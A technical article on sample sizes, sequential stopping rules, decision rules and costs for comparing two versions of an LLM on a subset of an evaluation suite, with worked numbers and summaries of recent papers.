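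A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a change when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, noise hides it half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.80 in total. Setting the smallest difference that matters, $\delta$, equal to 2.80 standard errors gives the number of items $n_0$ for an endless supply, and then the number $n$ for a suite of $N$:

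$$n_0 = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2, \qquad n = \frac{n_0}{1 + (n_0-1)/N}$$

Here $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the paired difference per item, 0.0796 in the running example. For a 2-point drop, $n_0$ is about 1,560 and $n$ about 1,240. Using the old version's results as a control variate lowers the variance to 0.0682 and $n$ to about 1,090. Raising the power to 90% requires about 1,550 paired items, while a one-sided test for drops requires about 1,020.

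The number of items grows quickly as the difference shrinks. This table assumes that 8% of items change in every case.

| Smallest drop that matters | Items, if the target is this suite | Items, if the target is similar prompts in general |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 230 | 240 |
| 2 points | 1,240 | 1,560 |
| 1 point | 3,070 | 6,270 |
| 0.5 points | 4,840 | 25,100 |

Detecting a 1-point drop takes half of the suite's 6,000 items. If the developer wants to know whether performance dropped on similar prompts in general, even all 6,000 are slightly too few.

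By the same formula, the smallest drop that a 400-item test detects 80% of the time is 3.8 points, and with 100 items it is about 8 points. A set of 100 items is therefore useful for coarse screening, such as catching a training run that has broken the model's refusals, before the developer pays for a larger test. Yauney and colleagues also measured minimum detectable ability differences of several points or more for very small sets.

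The developer doesn't know $\sigma_D$ before the new version runs, so the best guess comes from earlier pairs of versions. Wang's rule of thumb, $p(1-p)$, would give 1,360 items here. If twice as many items changed as expected, the test would need about 2,060. Adjusting the size after the first few hundred items is fairly safe if the developer looks only at the total share of changed items, because that share doesn't show which version is ahead.

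Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked the formula on three real pairs of models. Samples of the size it gave detected the difference in 80–83% of trials. Kotawala also describes an easy mistake with standard calculators, some of which return the number of items for one of two separate samples. Users may then multiply that number by one minus the correlation to allow for pairing, which gives about half the items needed. In the running example, the result is 780 items instead of 1,560, and a test of that size would detect the drop only 56% of the time.

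Clustering can change the required number of items much more. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that 432 questions seemed enough to distinguish two models 6.6 points apart. Allowing for the correlation within subjects raised that number to 13,621, because most of the gap came from a few subjects. The running example is similar, with one category down 24 points and eleven unchanged. If the twelve categories were a random draw from many possible ones, the average drop of 2 points would have a standard error of 2 points, and more items from the same categories wouldn't reduce it. A developer who only wants to know about these twelve categories can ignore this, since the suite contains all of them.

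### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

With an ordinary test, checking the results as they arrive and stopping as soon as the difference looks clear raises the false-alarm rate. The measured difference fluctuates as items come in, so each look is another chance for it to be past the threshold by luck. If the two versions are equally good, five evenly spaced looks at the 5% level produce a false alarm about 14% of the time, and ten looks about 19%.

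Group sequential designs, which come from clinical trials, correct for this by making each look stricter. The developer fixes the number of looks in advance. In Pocock's design with five looks, the threshold is 2.41 standard errors every time instead of 1.96, which brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. Keeping 80% power for a 2-point drop then takes up to 1,450 items in the running example, in batches of about 290. The average number depends on the true change:

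| True change | Fixed test | Five looks, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,240 | 1,420 |
| 2-point drop | 1,240 | 1,000 |
| 5-point drop | 1,240 | 360 |

This design saves many items when the new version is much worse but uses extra items when nothing has changed. The O'Brien–Fleming design has a very strict threshold at the first look and one close to that of an ordinary single test at the last. It needs at most about 1,270 items here, but it rarely stops at the first look. In both designs, each batch should be a random sample with every category in proportion. If a batch held only the cheapest or easiest items, the test could stop on an unrepresentative result.

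In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) tried Pocock's design on a leaderboard of 206 models that answer questions about images. They compared 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the test usually let them skip at least 60% of the examples. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full set, and about 24% of all pairs were still unresolved at the end.

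Arviv and colleagues also ran a test closer to a release decision. They asked whether a new model beat the current one by at least 2 points, and stopped early if that became unlikely. This used 63% of the examples on average. These savings are relative to the full set, though. In the running example, a fixed sample of 1,240 already saves 79% of the suite, so a stopping rule should be judged by what it saves beyond that. Arviv and colleagues compare their method with a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. Their method separated 76% of pairs and the fixed sample separated 55%, but their test could keep running to the end of the set, so part of its advantage came from using more data on close pairs.

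### Rules that allow a look after every item

Applied to the running example, the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, uses only the changed items, as McNemar's test does, but takes them one at a time. It weighs an expected share of broken items of 50%, for equally good versions, against 62.5%, for a new version that is 2 points worse. The test keeps a running total:

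1. Add $\ln(0.625/0.5) = 0.22$ for each broken item.
2. Subtract 0.29 for each fixed item, because $\ln(0.375/0.5) = -0.29$.
3. Reject the new version if the total reaches 3.47.
4. Accept it if the total falls to −1.58.

These limits give a 2.5% chance of rejecting an equally good version and a 20% chance of accepting one that is 2 points worse. On average the test would need about 970 items if the new version is 2 points worse and 560 if it is equally good, compared with 1,560 for a fixed test without the finite-suite correction. However, a single run can need many more items than the average. The test also checks the ratio of broken to fixed items rather than the size of the drop, so if only 4% of items changed, the same ratio would mean a drop of 1 point.

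*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's test to repeated runs of AI agents and reports 78% fewer trials than a fixed plan. The verdict can be pass, fail or inconclusive, so a test with too few runs doesn't have to end in a pass.

A confidence sequence is more flexible. It gives an interval after every item, and the chance that even one of these intervals misses the true value is at most 5%. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build one by keeping a score for every possible pass rate. The score tends to grow when the results contradict that rate, and they discard the rate once its score reaches 20. They also use past models' results to choose the next item, but choosing items at random sometimes worked better.

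On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that a test valid at every look needed about 2.15 times as many items as a fixed-size test to resolve the same difference. In the running example, such a test would need about 2,150 items instead of 1,240. A group sequential design is a better choice for a developer who can plan five looks.

### Bayesian stopping

Bayesian rules start from a prior and update it with each result. The updated estimate is the same whatever made the developer stop, but this doesn't control how often an unchanged version triggers a false alarm. Stopping when the estimate is precise, rather than when one version seems better, limits these false alarms because the width of an interval is only weakly related to which version is ahead.

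*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes such a rule, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. The rule ends a test when the 97% interval for the score is less than 5 points wide, or when the interval has nearly stopped shrinking. In nine tests, each with about 200 items and ten repeats per item, it would have saved 57–97% of the runs. Stopping early changed the score by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most. Much of the saving probably came from cutting repeats, and a developer with unused items wouldn't have planned those repeats. A change of 2.2 points would also hide the drop in the running example.

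The intervals can also be too narrow. In Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time.

As a safeguard for rare events, the rule treats the interval as five times wider when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, so testing continues. Pilditch designed this for dangerous capabilities, where one success matters. On a safety suite where 1 means a safe answer, the rare events are unsafe answers, so the developer would have to score those as 1 for the safeguard to work.

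*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* applies early stopping to graded scores. It treats a score as normally distributed around the usual IRT curve $\mu$, with variance $k\mu(1-\mu)$. In the paper's tests $k$ was typically about 0.1, so each graded score was much less noisy than a pass/fail score, which has $k=1$. The test stops when it has ordered every pair of neighbouring models with 95% confidence or when the budget runs out. If the budget runs out first, it reports the remaining pairs as ties.

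Compared with adaptive tests of a fixed length, this saved 32% of the items and 39% of the cost, and the rank correlation fell only from 0.78 to 0.75. The cost fell by more than the number of items because the method gives priority to testing the cheaper model in an uncertain pair, which wouldn't help with two versions that cost the same. When the method ranked one model above another, it was right 99% of the time, but it called 51% of pairs ties, compared with 26% on the full data. It doesn't correct for comparing several pairs, and with five equally good models the chance of at least one false ordering would be about 18%.

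### Accept, reject or run more

A decision rule for versions needs a third outcome for unclear results. Suppose the developer can tolerate any drop smaller than 2 points. After running the planned sample, they calculate the 95% interval for the difference and apply three rules:

1. Accept the new version if the whole interval is above −2.
2. Reject it if the interval reaches −2 or lower and lies entirely below 0.
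3. Run more items if the interval contains both −2 and 0.

With 1,240 items, the interval extends about 1.4 points on either side of the estimate. The developer therefore accepts when the measured drop is less than 0.6 points, rejects when it is more than 1.4, and runs more items when it falls between the two.

| True change | Accept | Run more | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 17% | 3% |
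| 1-point drop | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| 2-point drop | 3% | 17% | 80% |

Running more items means looking at the results again, so the developer should plan for it. With two looks, Pocock's threshold is 2.18 standard errors instead of 1.96. If the result stays unclear, the test may continue until nearly the whole suite has run. The developer then knows the difference between the two versions on the full suite almost exactly and can compare it directly with the 2-point limit.

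Acceptance should depend on more than the average. A severe failure on any fixed critical item should block the version, whatever the interval shows, and every category should have met its quota. With 1,240 items, each category has about 103, which is enough to detect the 24-point drop in the damaged category well over 90% of the time, even after correcting for testing twelve categories.

In *ParEvalLayer*, Huang and Shen (2026) tested a similar rule on AI agents. The rule can promote the new system, reject it, continue testing or abstain, but it can't promote or reject until every group of tasks has enough results. They replayed completed benchmarks as if each had stopped early. On three benchmarks, 15–25% of the tasks were enough to reach the full run's decisions within their error limits. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, needed 90%, and on SWE-bench Lite too many comparisons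 were still unresolved at 95%. Their bootstrap resamples the observed tasks with replacement, which ignores how few tasks remain, so it is probably too cautious near the end of a benchmark. Even so, a developer with two close versions should budget for most of the suite.

Some events call for a larger run whatever the sample shows:

| Event | What to run |
|---|---|
| Public release | The full suite |
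| New or rewritten safety rule | Every item that concerns the rule, plus the usual sample |
| New base model | The full suite, because past results may no longer apply |
| New judge or scoring rule | The new judge on both versions' stored answers |
| Poor fit to the IRT model, or low similarity to past models | The full suite |
| Result still unclear when the budget runs out | The rest of the suite |

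Ling and colleagues add that full results are still needed to compare a model with published leaderboards and earlier work. Full runs also supply the old results that pairing and control variates need, so a developer who never runs the whole suite gradually loses the ability to test with fewer items.

### Adding up the cost

Counting items misses much of the cost. Ling and colleagues give the total for $K$ versions as

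$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{build}} + C_{\text{refresh}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} C_{\text{run},k}$$

Building the smaller test includes collecting past results, fitting the statistical model and validating it. Refreshing the test includes later checks and recalibration. Each run includes generating answers, judging them and falling back to a larger test if needed.

Suppose running and judging one item costs \$0.10 and an engineer's hour costs \$100. A full run then costs \$600 and a random sample of 1,240 items costs \$124. Suppose also, generously, that a compact set of 600 items chosen with IRT is as precise as the random sample. Each run of it costs \$60, plus \$50 per version for upkeep. Building and checking it takes 20 hours, or \$2,000. If the developer has no past results, running 30 calibration models on the full suite adds \$18,000. Dividing the cost of building by the saving per version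 gives the number of versions at which the compact set breaks even:

| Compared with | Past results on file | Past results to be bought |
|---|---|---|
| Full run every time | 5 versions | 41 versions |
| Random sample of 1,240 | 143 versions | 1,429 versions |

The compact set quickly pays for itself compared with the full suite. Compared with a random sample, which needs almost no preparation, it rarely does unless items are expensive. At \$10 per item, the compact set costs less overall than the random sample from the first version if past results are on file, but only after 284 versions if the developer has to buy them. Agent tests can cost this much or more. Bhardwaj gives the example of 50 scenarios run 100 times each at \$5–15 per run, which comes to \$25,000–75,000 for one check.

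Published break-even points usually compare reduced testing with the full run. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* reports a break-even point of about 70 model evaluations, because its calibration used 17 models at four temperatures, equivalent to 68 full runs. Calibrating at one temperature would lower this to about 17 but provide less data on each item.

The plan should account for waiting time separately from the number of runs. If a batch takes ten minutes, five looks take 50 minutes instead of ten, which rarely matters. If each agent task takes three hours, five looks take 15 hours, and a single fixed sample may be better even though it uses more runs.

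### What to report

A reader of the result needs enough detail to tell a sound comparison from a lucky one. Huang and Shen store the decision together with the rule that produced it, and Ling and colleagues recommend reporting items, model calls, judge calls, human review and waiting time separately. For a comparison of two versions, the report should give:

1. the smallest difference that matters, the false-alarm rate and the power, all fixed before the run
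2. how the developer chose the items, which past models influenced the choice and which kinds of item had no chance of selection
3. the number of items in total and in each category
4. the estimated difference with its interval, the method of calculation, and whether the interval concerns the suite or similar prompts in general
5. the number of broken and fixed items, with severe failures listed separately
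6. the number of looks and the stopping rule
7. the judge, the prompts and the sampling settings, and any change in them since the old version's run
8. the compact set's past errors on pairs of versions, beside those of random samples of the same size
9. every comparison that remained unresolved
10. the full cost, including calibration and upkeep

Kotawala suggests also reporting a resolution ratio, the number of items run divided by the number needed to detect a difference of the measured size with 80% power. If 400 items show a drop of 2 points in the running example, detecting a drop of that size for similar prompts in general would take 1,560 items. The ratio is therefore 400/1,560, or about 0.26, and the test was far too small. For a single comparison, the ratio contains the same information as a P value but is easier to act on because it shows roughly how much larger the next test should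 be.
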